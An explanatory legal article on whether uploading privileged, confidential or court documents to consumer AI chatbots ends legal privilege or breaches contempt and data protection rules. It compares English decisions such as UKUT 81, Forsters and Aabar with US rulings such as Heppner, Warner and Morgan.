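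Clients' privileged documents are also routinely stored on other companies' computers. In *Forsters*, the law firm's files were with KLDiscovery, an outside company that handles electronic documents, and KLDiscovery gave access to the wrong file. The High Court accepted that most of the clients' file was privileged, and nobody seems to have argued that the privilege had ended when the documents reached KLDiscovery. If it had, little would remain privileged, because most firms keep their email on other companies' servers.

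*Chia-Hsing Wang v Floreat Private Limited & Ors* concerned a much closer relationship, in which Wang had hired a company to run his private affairs, including finding lawyers and managing his litigation around the world. He later asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the company and others from using his confidential information, some of which was privileged. His claim rested on the idea that a service provider can hold a client's privileged material without becoming free to use it.

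The Court of Appeal went further in *Imerman v Tchenguiz* (2010), in which one man had copied another's confidential documents from a computer system in an office they shared. Having access to the documents did not entitle him to read them. The court said that the owner of confidential information can choose "to whom and in what circumstances and on what terms" to reveal it. The documents in dispute were not privileged, because a barrister had already removed those that were, but the court's reasoning applies to confidential information generally.

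These arrangements usually involve a contract or an obvious duty of secrecy, and a consumer chatbot offers less of either. They show that storing a copy on someone else's server does not by itself end confidentiality, but a judge could still decide that a particular provider's terms are too loose to preserve it.

### When the opponent already has the documents

*Forsters*, the case of the 3,300 documents sent by mistake, is the most useful recent one because the documents went to the opposing party. The firm acted for a couple who were suing their neighbour, Zia Uddin, over noise and rights of way. He received roughly 95 per cent of the couple's file, including their barrister's advice, draft court documents and emails to experts.

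Uddin saw the mistake at once and wrote the next morning to condemn it as a breach of confidentiality. Then he changed his mind and refused to delete the files. He put some of the privileged material into witness statements for his own claim against two of the firm's employees, and argued that he should be able to use it to establish the truth.

The judge made Uddin give everything back. When an opponent receives privileged documents through an "obvious mistake", the court will normally try to put everyone back where they were before it happened. It does not weigh the client's privilege against the opponent's wish to prove something, because it is already settled law that privilege comes first. The High Court accepted that the mistake had "compromised" the documents' confidentiality, and that Uddin could not forget the barrister's advice. But the damage was partial, and the court could still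 repair most of it.

It would be odd if the couple kept their privilege after their opponent had read almost the whole file, while an asylum seeker lost hers because a copy of one email was sitting unread in a ChatGPT account. Forsters sent the wrong file by accident, whereas Mohammed uploaded his emails on purpose and misunderstood only the consequences, so a judge could decide that his was not the kind of mistake a court should undo. But the clients did not choose to disclose anything in either case, and no opponent has a copy of the asylum seeker's email that the court needs to get back.

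These decisions suggest that a private upload to a consumer AI tool does not usually end privilege against an opponent. The risk is greater if the solicitor left model training switched on, and greater still if the solicitor shared the chat by a public link. No English court has yet decided the point, and an opponent could cite the Upper Tribunal, whose decisions have high standing.

### What Birss said about privilege

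Birss discussed UKUT 81 in paragraph 24 of his speech, after asking whether advice from a chatbot could ever be privileged. In paragraph 25 he said that, even if the law extended privilege to such advice, "on the current approach" it would not seem to cover exchanges with public AI systems, because they do not appear to be confidential. This gives the tribunal some support. Birss qualified his view by saying that there may be more to say about the facts, but that nobody can assume confidentiality survives.

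Birss was talking about a conversation that starts in the chatbot, such as a homeowner asking ChatGPT whether she can sue her builder. Her exchange could be privileged only if it was confidential from the start. Mohammed's emails, however, were probably privileged before he uploaded them, so a court would have to decide whether the upload ended that privilege. Birss did not discuss the decisions on limited waiver and mistaken disclosure, which deal with that question.

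In paragraph 26, Birss said that if a lawyer uses a secure AI system to help prepare advice, it is "hard to see how that could have an impact on privilege". Lawyers have always consulted other sources, such as textbooks, without endangering their clients' privilege. The comparison is imperfect, since consulting a textbook does not normally involve disclosing the client's details. But his view fits the usual treatment of typists and cloud hosts, and it should reassure firms that use enterprise AI tools on proper terms. Because he assumed a secure system, the speech leaves open what happens when a lawyer puts an already privileged document into a public one.

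### The chat transcripts in *Cork v Smith*

A lawyer's chats with an AI tool can also become evidence. Osborne Clarke thinks the prompts and answers will probably count as "documents" under the court rules, which define a document as anything in which information is recorded. A party may therefore have to disclose them unless they are privileged.

The High Court's *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (2026) began as a routine application to replace an insolvency practitioner who was moving to a new firm. Judge Mullen asked the applicants' solicitors, Pinsent Masons, what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. They replied by quoting a rule that does not exist. When he asked where the words came from, they said in a second letter that the words were a summary. He could not accept this, and ordered the lawyers responsible to explain in witness statements what had happened and whether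 AI had generated the text.

Along with the statements, Pinsent Masons produced about 59 pages of a junior solicitor's chats with an AI program that the firm was testing. In them, the program made up the rule, then repeatedly advised the solicitor to check it. The solicitor also rejected an apology that the program had included in a draft to the court. The judge quoted the chats at length and praised the firm for being "full and frank" in providing them.

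The judge did not rule on whether the chats were privileged. The directions he quotes called for an explanation from the lawyers, not transcripts, and the judgment records no argument about privilege. There could have been one, because the solicitor was preparing letters for clients in court proceedings, which makes the chats look rather like a lawyer's working papers. Any privilege in them would belong to the clients, not to Pinsent Masons. The clients had new solicitors and a barrister at the hearing, but the judgment does not record whether they agreed to the disclosure.

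In *Cork v Smith*, Judge Mullen was concerned with whether solicitors had misled him. A firm in that position has a strong reason to produce its AI chats voluntarily, which it would not have in an ordinary disclosure dispute. The case is therefore not authority that an opponent can demand a lawyer's AI chats. No one in the case suggested that using the firm's own program had ended the clients' privilege.

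### An opponent demands the advice

Suppose a café owner is suing her landlord in the Business and Property Courts over a leaking roof. Her solicitor emails her that the claim is weak because she waited eight months to report the leak. He pastes the email into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a shorter version. A week later he uses the same account to draft a letter to the landlord's solicitors, and forgets to delete a line at the top about shortening his advice to his client. Those solicitors demand the original email and the whole chat.

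The landlord would first have to show that he was entitled to more disclosure. As the High Court explained in *Clements*, a judge must find that a further order is reasonable and proportionate. An order that widens an existing one must also be necessary for deciding the case justly. He could probably show this, since when the café owner reported the leak is central to the dispute. But the email's relevance would not overcome privilege.

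The café owner would then have to show that the email was privileged to begin with. Her solicitor could say in a witness statement who wrote it and when, and that its purpose was to give legal advice. He would not have to reveal the advice itself. In *Forsters* the judge accepted general descriptions of the privileged documents, partly because more detail would have undermined the privilege the firm was trying to protect.

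The landlord might argue that she had waived privilege, but this should fail because she has not relied on the advice in court, and the stray line reveals only that her solicitor gave her some. The landlord would do better to argue that the email was no longer confidential. The details of the upload would then matter: which account the solicitor used, what the terms were that day, whether training was on, whether he created a link to the chat, and whether he has deleted it.

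It is slightly unclear who would have to prove these things. The person claiming privilege normally has to establish it, including confidentiality, but the landlord is the one saying that a confidential email later stopped being confidential. In practice the solicitor knows the facts, and a judge dissatisfied with his account could order a fuller witness statement. The solicitor would then be giving evidence of his own probable breach of duty, so the café owner might well need another lawyer, as the clients in *Cork v Smith* did.

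What the judge ordered would probably depend on what this evidence showed.

| What happened to the email | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Training was off, and nobody outside OpenAI could open the chat | The judge refuses the landlord's request |
| Training was on, but there is no sign that anyone read the chat | Probably the same, although a judge who followed UKUT 81 could order the café owner to hand over the email |
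| The solicitor shared the chat by a link, and a search engine listed it | Privilege is in real danger, depending on how many people could find the chat and did |
| The solicitor attached the chat to his letter by mistake | The judge probably orders the landlord to return it and not to use it |

If the judge did order the café owner to hand over the email, the landlord would no doubt ask for the rest of her solicitor's file. He should not get it. Courts order further disclosure after a waiver to stop a party from using the helpful parts of legal advice and hiding the rest, and she has not used any of her solicitor's advice. The order should cover only the email and ChatGPT's shorter version.

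If the landlord already has the text, she should act quickly. Forsters knew about its mistake on 19 August 2025 but did not go to court until 7 October, because it was still trying to persuade Uddin to cooperate. The judge thought it should have moved much faster. The delay did not defeat the claim because the claim was so strong, but he said he might consider the delay when deciding costs.

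## Clients and litigants who put their own cases into chatbots

The judges in UKUT 81 were addressing lawyers, but clients paste legal papers into chatbots too, and people without a lawyer often have nobody else to ask. In an April 2026 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Sir Colin Birss said that unrepresented litigants all over the world are drafting more of their court material with AI. He said some of it is very long and wrong, but that he and other judges had quite often found the case set out more clearly than they expected.

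A client owes no professional duty to keep her own affairs secret, so no regulator will object if she shows her solicitor's letters to a neighbour or a newspaper. Her risk is losing privilege, which belongs to her and which she can give up herself. Mohammed's clients could at least say that they had never agreed to what he did.

The risk to a client's legal privilege depends on what she types into the chatbot. A letter of advice from her solicitor is already privileged, and if she pastes it in, a court would have to decide whether the upload ended that privilege. If she asks the chatbot itself for advice, the conversation may never have been privileged.

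### Pasting in a lawyer's advice

Suppose a restaurant manager is claiming unfair dismissal. Her solicitor emails her, advising her to accept £9,000 because she ignored two written warnings. She thinks this is too low, so she pastes the email into her personal ChatGPT account and asks whether the advice is right.

Her former employer could argue that she has waived privilege, because she had the authority to do so and uploaded the email on purpose. But courts judge waiver by what the client's conduct objectively meant, and a client who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion is not telling her former employer that he may read the email. The rule on limited waiver should help her too, since few lawyers would expect the employer to get hold of the email if she had shown it to her brother-in-law in confidence. However, OpenAI promises her less confidentiality in its standard terms than a trusted relative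 would.

The employer could argue instead that the email is no longer confidential. On this point, her position is much the same as if her solicitor had uploaded the email, because the account, the settings and the provider's terms matter more than who uploaded it.

She could lose privilege much more easily by sending her employer a letter that ChatGPT drafted in the same conversation. The solicitor's advice is in that conversation, so ChatGPT may work some of it into the draft. A letter that mentions her solicitor's view may reveal the advice, and if she relies on that view before the employment tribunal, she risks waiving privilege in the ordinary way. A lawyer would probably notice such a sentence and cut it, but someone writing her own letters might not.

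Law firms warn clients in stronger terms than the authorities support. Carter Camerons writes that a document loses its privilege once it is in a public AI tool, whether the client or the lawyer put it there, and that the same applies to anything else entered into the tool or produced by it. It cites UKUT 81, but no client had uploaded anything in that case, and the tribunal's remark about public AI tools was obiter even for lawyers. Enyo Law is more careful, saying that discussing legal advice with a public AI platform "may result in a loss of confidentiality". It advises companies to forbid staff from putting privileged material into Claude or ChatGPT.

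This advice is sensible, because a client gives up little by keeping her solicitor's emails out of a chatbot and could lose a lot if a judge took the strict view. But as of early December 2026, no English court appears to have decided whether a client ends privilege in her lawyer's advice by uploading it herself.

### Asking the chatbot for advice

Birss tried this himself the week before his speech. He typed into the public version of ChatGPT that his builder had broken his window while fixing his kitchen, and asked whether he could sue. The reply began "Short answer: yes, potentially". It then covered negligence, contract, remedies, how to write to the builder and ask about his insurance, and how to bring a claim, particularly on the small claims track. It ended with an offer of a more precise view if Birss explained how the accident had happened, whether there was anything in writing and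 whether the builder accepted responsibility.

Birss pointed out that a new client has the same conversation with a lawyer. If a legal professional had given ChatGPT's answers, privilege would have covered the whole exchange, including the follow-up questions. He said that anyone who wanted the law to treat ChatGPT in the same way would have to deal with *R (Prudential) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013, but he did not say whether the law should do so.

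In that case the tax authorities wanted documents about a tax avoidance scheme on which accountants had advised the insurer Prudential. The advice was about tax law, and it would have been privileged if a solicitor had given it. The Supreme Court refused, by five to two, to extend legal advice privilege to the accountants. Lord Neuberger, for the majority, thought the consequences of an extension were hard to predict. If privilege covered any professional who gave legal advice, courts would have to decide which occupations counted and what to do when legal advice was mixed with other kinds. Parliament had also legislated on the assumption that the privilege was confined to lawyers, and he thought any change should be left to Parliament. Lord Sumption, dissenting, thought that the privilege belongs to the client and should depend on the job the adviser is doing rather than the adviser's title.

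The argument for extending legal advice privilege to ChatGPT is weaker than the argument for extending it to accountants. Even Lord Sumption was considering members of a profession whose ordinary work includes legal advice, and a chatbot belongs to no profession. The practical problem that worried the majority would also be greater, because people ask the same program about broken windows, rashes and recipes. *Prudential* binds every court below the Supreme Court, so a homeowner who asks ChatGPT whether she can sue has no legal advice privilege in the answer.

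Parliament could change this. Birss recalled that after a court refused in the 1980s to extend common law privilege to legal advice from patent agents, Parliament gave them their own privilege in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A similar statute for chatbots would need to define which ones qualified and address the objection, in paragraph 25 of his speech, that exchanges with public systems do not appear to be confidential.

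Birss did not discuss litigation privilege, which looks more promising for the homeowner because it does not require a lawyer. A chat about how to word her claim probably meets the dominant purpose test if the builder has already refused to pay and she has threatened to sue, but an idle question on the day the window broke probably does not. She would still have to persuade a judge that the chat was confidential.

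If a homeowner's dispute with her builder over a broken window is on the small claims track, he would have little chance to ask for her chatbot conversations, because each side normally sends the other only the documents it intends to rely on. In a larger claim he could ask for them, and they might help his case. Chatbots prompt users for more detail, and a homeowner might well type that the frame had been rotten for years.

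### Using AI to prepare for a lawyer

People also use chatbots to organise their thoughts before they see a solicitor. A recent High Court decision may help them, although it did not concern AI. In *Aabar Holdings S.À.R.L. & Ors v Glencore PLC & Ors*, decided by Mr Justice Picken (2026), investors suing the mining and trading company Glencore wanted internal documents that it had withheld as privileged, although no lawyer had sent or received them.

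The dispute concerned Glencore's "client group", the people within a company whose job is to seek and receive its legal advice. The investors said that documents passing between members of this group were privileged only if they were meant for a lawyer or revealed a communication with one. Picken held instead that legal advice privilege covers any document that members of the group create or send one another for the dominant purpose of seeking legal advice. A lawyer's working papers are privileged, and he saw no reason to treat the client's differently, since the two are "the mirror image of each other".

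In one of Picken's examples, a client writes himself notes the day before his first meeting with a lawyer. He plans to tell the lawyer what is in them, but not to hand them over. Picken thought it would make no sense to protect a memorandum written for the lawyer but not those notes.

Suppose a shop owner gives ChatGPT six months of messages from a supplier and asks for a timeline to take to her solicitor. This is close to Picken's example, and a timeline she had written by hand would very probably be privileged. Using ChatGPT creates three difficulties.

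The shop owner's purpose may not be clear enough. Picken agreed with a passage in the textbook *The Law of Privilege*, edited by Bankim Thanki, on what the author intended when creating the document. The book describes protection as doubtful if the author had not yet decided whether to take the document's contents to a lawyer. Many people consult a chatbot to find out whether a lawyer is worth paying for. The shop owner is safer if she already has an appointment, and safer still if she says in the prompt what the timeline is for.

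It is also unclear whether the timeline counts as her own document or as material from a third party. *Aabar* applies to documents that the client creates. Under a Court of Appeal rule that Picken quoted, legal advice privilege does not cover material that a client collects from third parties to instruct a lawyer. If ChatGPT is a tool, like a spreadsheet that sorts messages by date, the timeline is hers. If it is more like a consultant who reads the messages and picks out the important ones, the rule about third parties could defeat her claim to privilege. A plain timeline seems closer to the spreadsheet, but an assessment of her chances of winning seems closer to the consultant, and *Prudential* would then be a problem as well.

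The last difficulty is confidentiality. The documents in *Aabar* had stayed inside Glencore, so Picken had no reason to consider what happens when a client's notes are also on a chatbot provider's servers. A company could largely solve this problem by using an enterprise AI tool on suitable terms, but the other two problems would remain.

Companies have a further reason for caution because Picken did not directly address which employees count as the client, as Brick Court Chambers' *Commercial Court judgment on legal advice privilege and Three Rivers (No. 5)* (2026) notes. If a personnel assistant outside the client group uses Copilot to summarise the facts for the company's lawyers, *Aabar* does not protect the summary, even if the software is secure. The decision may also be overturned. 4 Stone Buildings' *Richard Hill KC and Gregory Denton-Cox continue to act for Glencore plc* (2026) reports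 that the investors have permission to take it to the Court of Appeal, which does not appear to have given judgment yet.

### United States v. Heppner

No English judge has yet ruled on a client's chatbot conversations, but American judges have. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) decided that no protection covered what a person under criminal investigation typed into a publicly available AI platform. He thought he was the first judge in the country to decide the question.

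Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. He had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare what his counsel called reports outlining his defence strategy, with arguments on the facts and the law. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home at the time of his arrest in November 2025.

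His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because Heppner had typed in things they had told him, had created the documents in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

American attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements, and perhaps all of them. He considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to reject the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into a chatbot is like using an online word processor, and so is not a communication with anybody. Rakoff replied that using a word processor is not in itself privileged, and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who owes duties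 and can face discipline.

Rakoff relied heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 in deciding that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Under the policy, Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude replies, uses the data for training, and may disclose it to third parties, including regulators. He also read the policy as warning users that Anthropic might disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited the January 2026 order in the newspapers' case against OpenAI, in which a judge found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily give to a provider that keeps them in the normal course of business.

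Of these decisions, this one comes closest to supporting UKUT 81, and unlike the Upper Tribunal, Rakoff looked at the provider's terms. But he considered them only generally, and did not say in his opinion which settings Heppner had chosen or whether anyone at Anthropic had read his chats. The government found the chats in Heppner's home and had not obtained them from Anthropic.

Rakoff found the purpose of the chats harder to decide. He considered whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he later passed the results to his lawyers. When the prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. An unprivileged document does not become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer, so handing the documents to counsel afterwards did not help Heppner.

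Rakoff said that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a skilled professional whose work for a lawyer is covered by the privilege. American courts have extended the privilege to people such as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances. Rakoff did not decide whether the same rule would apply to a chatbot, or explain how a client following a lawyer's instructions would overcome the problem of the privacy policy.

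In a footnote, the judge said that even if the information from Heppner's lawyers had been privileged, Heppner would have waived the privilege by typing it into Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider. This is probably the most worrying passage in the opinion for a client who pastes a solicitor's email into a chatbot.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation and is roughly the American counterpart of litigation privilege. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own initiative. His counsel conceded that the documents had affected counsel's strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier New York decision, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected material that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. A rule of criminal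 procedure shields a defendant's own papers from pretrial disclosure, but it did not help Heppner because the FBI had seized his documents under a search warrant.

### American rulings that protected the chats

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) in Michigan decided a similar dispute the other way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case against Gilbarco, and Patti refused the company's demand for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

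Some of his reasons were not about AI. Gilbarco had filed its motion late, and he thought the material was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the trouble of producing. He also held that the work product doctrine protected it. The federal rule covers documents that a party prepares for litigation, even if the party has no lawyer. He found that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", although he accepted that people may be running them behind the scenes.

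Gilbarco had cited no case for its theory of waiver, only a legal news article. Patti agreed with Warner that the theory would destroy work product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment. He told the company that its preoccupation with her use of AI "needs to abate". He also refused Warner's request for Gilbarco's internal investigation reports, reasoning that neither side should see the other's thinking.

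In Colorado, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave fuller reasons in March in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. Archie Morgan was suing his former employer for discrimination without a lawyer. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate. She accepted that public chatbots collect users' data for training, but Google also hosts millions of people's emails, and she did not think everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality. The argument for privacy might even be stronger for chatbots, since their makers design them to engage people and they invite candid disclosure.

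The court in *Tym v. Cerno* also adopted the reasoning in *Morgan*, but only "at this time and for this case", according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. In June the Texas Business Court extended the protection to a non-lawyer acting for a company in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. According to the law firm Foley, Judge Grant Dorfman read the ChatGPT conversations privately and decided that such chats can be work product under the Texas rules. He still ordered the company to hand over some pages that did not qualify.

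In *Heppner*, Rakoff held that the documents were never work product, because no lawyer had prepared or requested them. Foley is therefore not quite right to say that *Warner* and *Morgan* found no waiver of work product protection while *Heppner* found one. Rakoff's footnote about waiver concerned attorney-client privilege, and Patti accepted that voluntarily telling a third party can waive that privilege. The judges mainly disagree about whether the law protects a litigant's own thinking or only a lawyer's, so *Warner* is little help to an American client who pastes a lawyer's advice into ChatGPT.

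### What carries over to English law

An English judge may find these decisions interesting but does not have to follow them. Several depend on the wording of American rules, and *Warner* and *Morgan* were decided by magistrate judges, who handle pretrial disputes over evidence. The table compares the decisions' main points with the nearest English law.

| American point | Nearest English law | Probable result in England |
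|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is not a lawyer (*Heppner*) | *Prudential* confines legal advice privilege to lawyers | The same |
| Telling the provider what a lawyer said waives privilege (*Heppner*) | A client can share advice with one person and keep it from others | Better for the client, if the advice is still confidential |
| A client's own preparations need a lawyer behind them (*Heppner*) | Litigation privilege can cover the client's own preparations | Better for the client |
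| Only disclosure that may reach an opponent ends protection (*Warner*, *Morgan*) | The document must remain confidential, but not necessarily secret from everyone | Uncertain, and probably similar for a private chat |
| A lawyer's direction might bring the chatbot within privilege (left open in *Heppner*) | Legal advice privilege does not cover material that a lawyer or client gathers from third parties | Direction helps less than in America |

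Heppner might have done better in England. He was expecting a prosecution and preparing his defence, which is the sort of purpose litigation privilege protects, and nobody would have asked whether a lawyer had told him to do it. After *Aabar*, he could also have argued that the reports were a client's working papers. The prosecution's best reply would have been to cite Anthropic's privacy policy. Given Birss's doubts about public systems, an English judge might well share Rakoff's view of the policy. But the judge would have more reason to ask what the provider had actually done with the chats.

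Enyo Law, an English firm, advises clients to discuss any use of AI in a dispute with their lawyers first, and probably to let the lawyers direct it. This advice seems sound, mainly for practical reasons. A solicitor's email asking the client to prepare a timeline is good evidence of why the timeline exists, and the solicitor can choose a secure tool. But a solicitor's instruction would not make ChatGPT part of the legal team under English law, nor would it make a consumer account confidential.

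### Documents that came from the other side

Litigants also receive their opponent's documents, which they may not share freely. The American judges who protected litigants' chats were much stricter about these documents. Dominguez Braswell made Morgan name the AI tool he had used, because he seemed to have given it some of his former employer's confidential information and the company was entitled to know where it had gone. She also amended the order governing confidential documents to bar him from putting them into mainstream tools such as the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Morgan had complained that restrictions would leave him at a disadvantage against a law firm with its own AI, but his own proposed wording would have banned any tool whose terms let the provider train on the data or have people review it.

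On 2 December 2026 a court in Kansas applied an order of this kind to an AI agent, a program that can work through files by itself. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself without a lawyer against a trademark claim by Airbnb, had given OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files had stayed on his own drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it. Tillman conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report, and he had not first given the written assurances about deletion, access and security that the order required.

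In English courts, a party may normally use documents disclosed by the other side only for the case in which they were disclosed, under rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules. A litigant could fairly argue that asking ChatGPT to summarise her opponent's emails is a use for that case. This is harder to argue if she has left on the setting that lets OpenAI use her chats to improve its models. In a commercial case, the judge may also have ordered limits on who can see sensitive documents, and a litigant who puts one into a chatbot could be in contempt of court even if rule 31.22 would allow it.

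### Family court papers

The risk of contempt is most serious for parents in private proceedings about their children. They often have no lawyer and may have to respond quickly to long and upsetting reports. Some use AI. Enyo Law cites *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that a litigant who had relied on false citations had not meant to mislead it. The court also said that AI can help litigants who use it properly.

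Section 12 of the Administration of Justice Act 1960 makes it a contempt of court to publish information about most proceedings concerning children that a court hears in private. The ban covers the substance of witness statements, experts' reports and what people say at the hearing. In *Re B (A Child) (Disclosure)* (2004), Mr Justice Munby said that information is published whenever defamation law would treat it as published, so showing a report to a single friend can count as publication.

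Suppose a father uploads a report on his daughter's welfare by Cafcass, the service that advises family courts in England, and asks ChatGPT how to respond to it. It is uncertain whether he has published the report. Defamation law generally requires that the words reach another person, so he could argue that software processed the report and nobody read it. The counterargument is that OpenAI now has a copy that some of its staff may open.

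Rule 12.75 of the Family Procedure Rules lets a parent give information about the case to another person where this is necessary to get support, advice or assistance with it through a confidential discussion. Parents rely on this to talk to a relative or to a lay adviser who helps them in court. The father could argue that the rule also covers his use of a chatbot, but its wording fits people much better than software. He would also have to show that he needed the chatbot's help and that the discussion was confidential. If a judge thinks that discussions with a consumer chatbot aren't confidential, the rule doesn't protect him.

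The reasoning in UKUT 81 would put him in an even worse position. The rules never allow a parent to communicate information about these proceedings to the public at large. If uploading a document placed it in the public domain, a father who uploaded a welfare report for help understanding it would have published information about his daughter's case. The Upper Tribunal was not considering family cases, and a family judge would probably want better evidence before finding a parent in contempt on that basis. A finding can lead to a fine or prison, so the court must be sure of the facts. In reported decisions, no English court appears to have punished a parent simply for a private upload to a chatbot.

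Sharing the chat by a public link would be far more dangerous, because strangers could then read the report. If the report identified his daughter, the father might also commit an offence under section 97 of the Children Act 1989.

Divorcing couples who are arguing only about money face a somewhat different restriction. Each must give the other detailed financial information, including bank statements and pension values, and may use what they receive only for the case. A wife who uploads her husband's bank statements to check his sums is arguably using them for the case, but the concern about training also applies.

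In any of these proceedings, a litigant can ask the judge for permission before uploading anything, or use a chatbot without giving it the papers. The father can ask what a court considers when parents disagree about where a child should live, as long as he leaves out the report's details about his daughter.

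## Data protection law and reports to the Information Commissioner

Data protection law exempts purely personal and household activity, so a woman who pastes her own divorce papers into ChatGPT at home usually has no duties under it. The exemption does not cover law firms. Mohammed told the Upper Tribunal that he now realised his uploads were a data breach, and they arguably were one in the legal sense as well as the everyday one. The judges thought uploads like his should be reported to the ICO. That was sensible advice for him, but as a general rule it goes further than the statute.

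The statute is UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. Its official title is still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on sending data abroad but did not change its definition of a personal data breach. The Act also replaced the Information Commissioner with the Information Commission, which still uses the name ICO in its announcements.

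### Controllers and processors

A controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of using personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For example, a law firm that decides to have a refusal letter summarised is a controller, and an agency that types the firm's dictation is a processor. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in the United Kingdom* explains that both have direct legal obligations, but the processor has fewer.

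Under Article 28, a firm may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it must have a binding contract with each one. The contract must describe the data and what the processor will do with it. The processor must promise to act only on the firm's documented instructions, keep the data secure and bind its staff to secrecy. It also needs the firm's permission to bring in subcontractors, and must delete or return the data when the service ends.

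OpenAI offers business customers a contract of this kind. Personal accounts, including paid ones, normally come without one, and turning off training does not create one. OpenAI itself decides to use consumer chats to improve its models or investigate misuse, which makes it a controller for those purposes. The solicitor has therefore given the letter to a second controller.

Data protection law deals with typists and cloud hosts more neatly than the duty of confidentiality does, because the UK GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes a controller's processors. A firm that sends a file to a typing agency under an Article 28 contract has therefore not given it to a third party, but a firm that uploads the file to a consumer chatbot probably has.

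The firm also needs a lawful basis for the upload. Tech Defused's *AI privacy risks put users and small firms on notice* quotes the ICO as telling organisations that use generative AI to identify a lawful basis, minimise the data and set retention periods. Every lawful basis except consent requires the use of the data to be necessary for some purpose. Explaining a refusal to a client is a good purpose, but giving a copy of the document to a company that may train on it is hard to call necessary when there are safer ways to produce a summary.

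### Sensitive data and transfers abroad

Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, religious beliefs, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and sexual orientation, among other things. An asylum refusal letter can cover several of these, because they are often the reason the client fled. It might record that she converted to Christianity, joined an opposition party and has scars from torture. If it also mentions her arrest at a protest, that is probably criminal offence data, which Article 10 restricts separately.

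A firm may not use Article 9 data unless one of the listed conditions applies. Lawyers usually rely on the condition for legal claims. It lets a solicitor keep and read the letter, and should also cover putting it into an enterprise tool on suitable terms. But this condition also requires the use to be necessary, which is hard to show for an upload to a consumer tool. The client could give explicit consent instead, but only for her own data.

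Sending the letter to OpenAI in the United States also triggers the rules on international transfers. Since the 2025 Act, ministers can approve a country if its standard of data protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's. The UK has approved the United States only for companies that have joined a certification scheme. To send data to other companies there, a firm normally needs a contract with approved data protection clauses, and it must reasonably conclude that the data will be protected to the same "not materially lower" standard. Business customers can get those clauses from their AI provider, while a solicitor with a personal account generally has only the consumer terms. There is an exception for transfers necessary for legal claims, but a solicitor who wanted a quicker summary would struggle to rely on it.

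### Whether a deliberate upload is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that has one of several results, including "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". Uploading a document to a personal ChatGPT account plausibly results in unauthorised disclosure or access, but it is less clearly a breach of security when the person uploading the document was allowed to have it and meant to send it.

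The case for a breach is strongest when an employee ignores the firm's rules. Suppose a firm bans consumer chatbots and a paralegal pastes in a client's letter anyway. Article 32(4) of UK GDPR requires the firm to take steps to ensure that staff handle personal data only on its instructions. The paralegal has ignored those instructions, so one of the firm's safeguards has failed, even though she was entitled to open the file. Hospital staff who look up their neighbours' records also misuse access they were given. ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) counts over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between January and mid-November, including some about staff viewing the records of people they know.

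The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has applied this reasoning to chatbots. Its *Caution* (2024) describes several breach reports about employees who had shared patients' or customers' data with a chatbot, and warns that the company behind the chatbot could gain unauthorised access to that data. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, adds that staff often did this on their own initiative, against their employer's rules. The Netherlands applies the EU GDPR, which defines a breach in the same words as the UK GDPR, but British courts do not have to follow a Dutch regulator.

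Mohammed's case is harder, because he ran the firm. By his own account, the firm occasionally used AI to summarise decision letters, so nobody had disobeyed its instructions. His lawyer could argue that the firm's security had worked as intended and the firm had made a bad decision. A charity that sells its donor list without permission breaks data protection law, but few people would say it had suffered a breach of security. If every unlawful disclosure were a personal data breach, the words "breach of security" would add nothing to the definition. On this view, Mohammed's uploads were not a personal data breach, though they were unlawful processing because he lacked a proper basis and an Article 28 contract.

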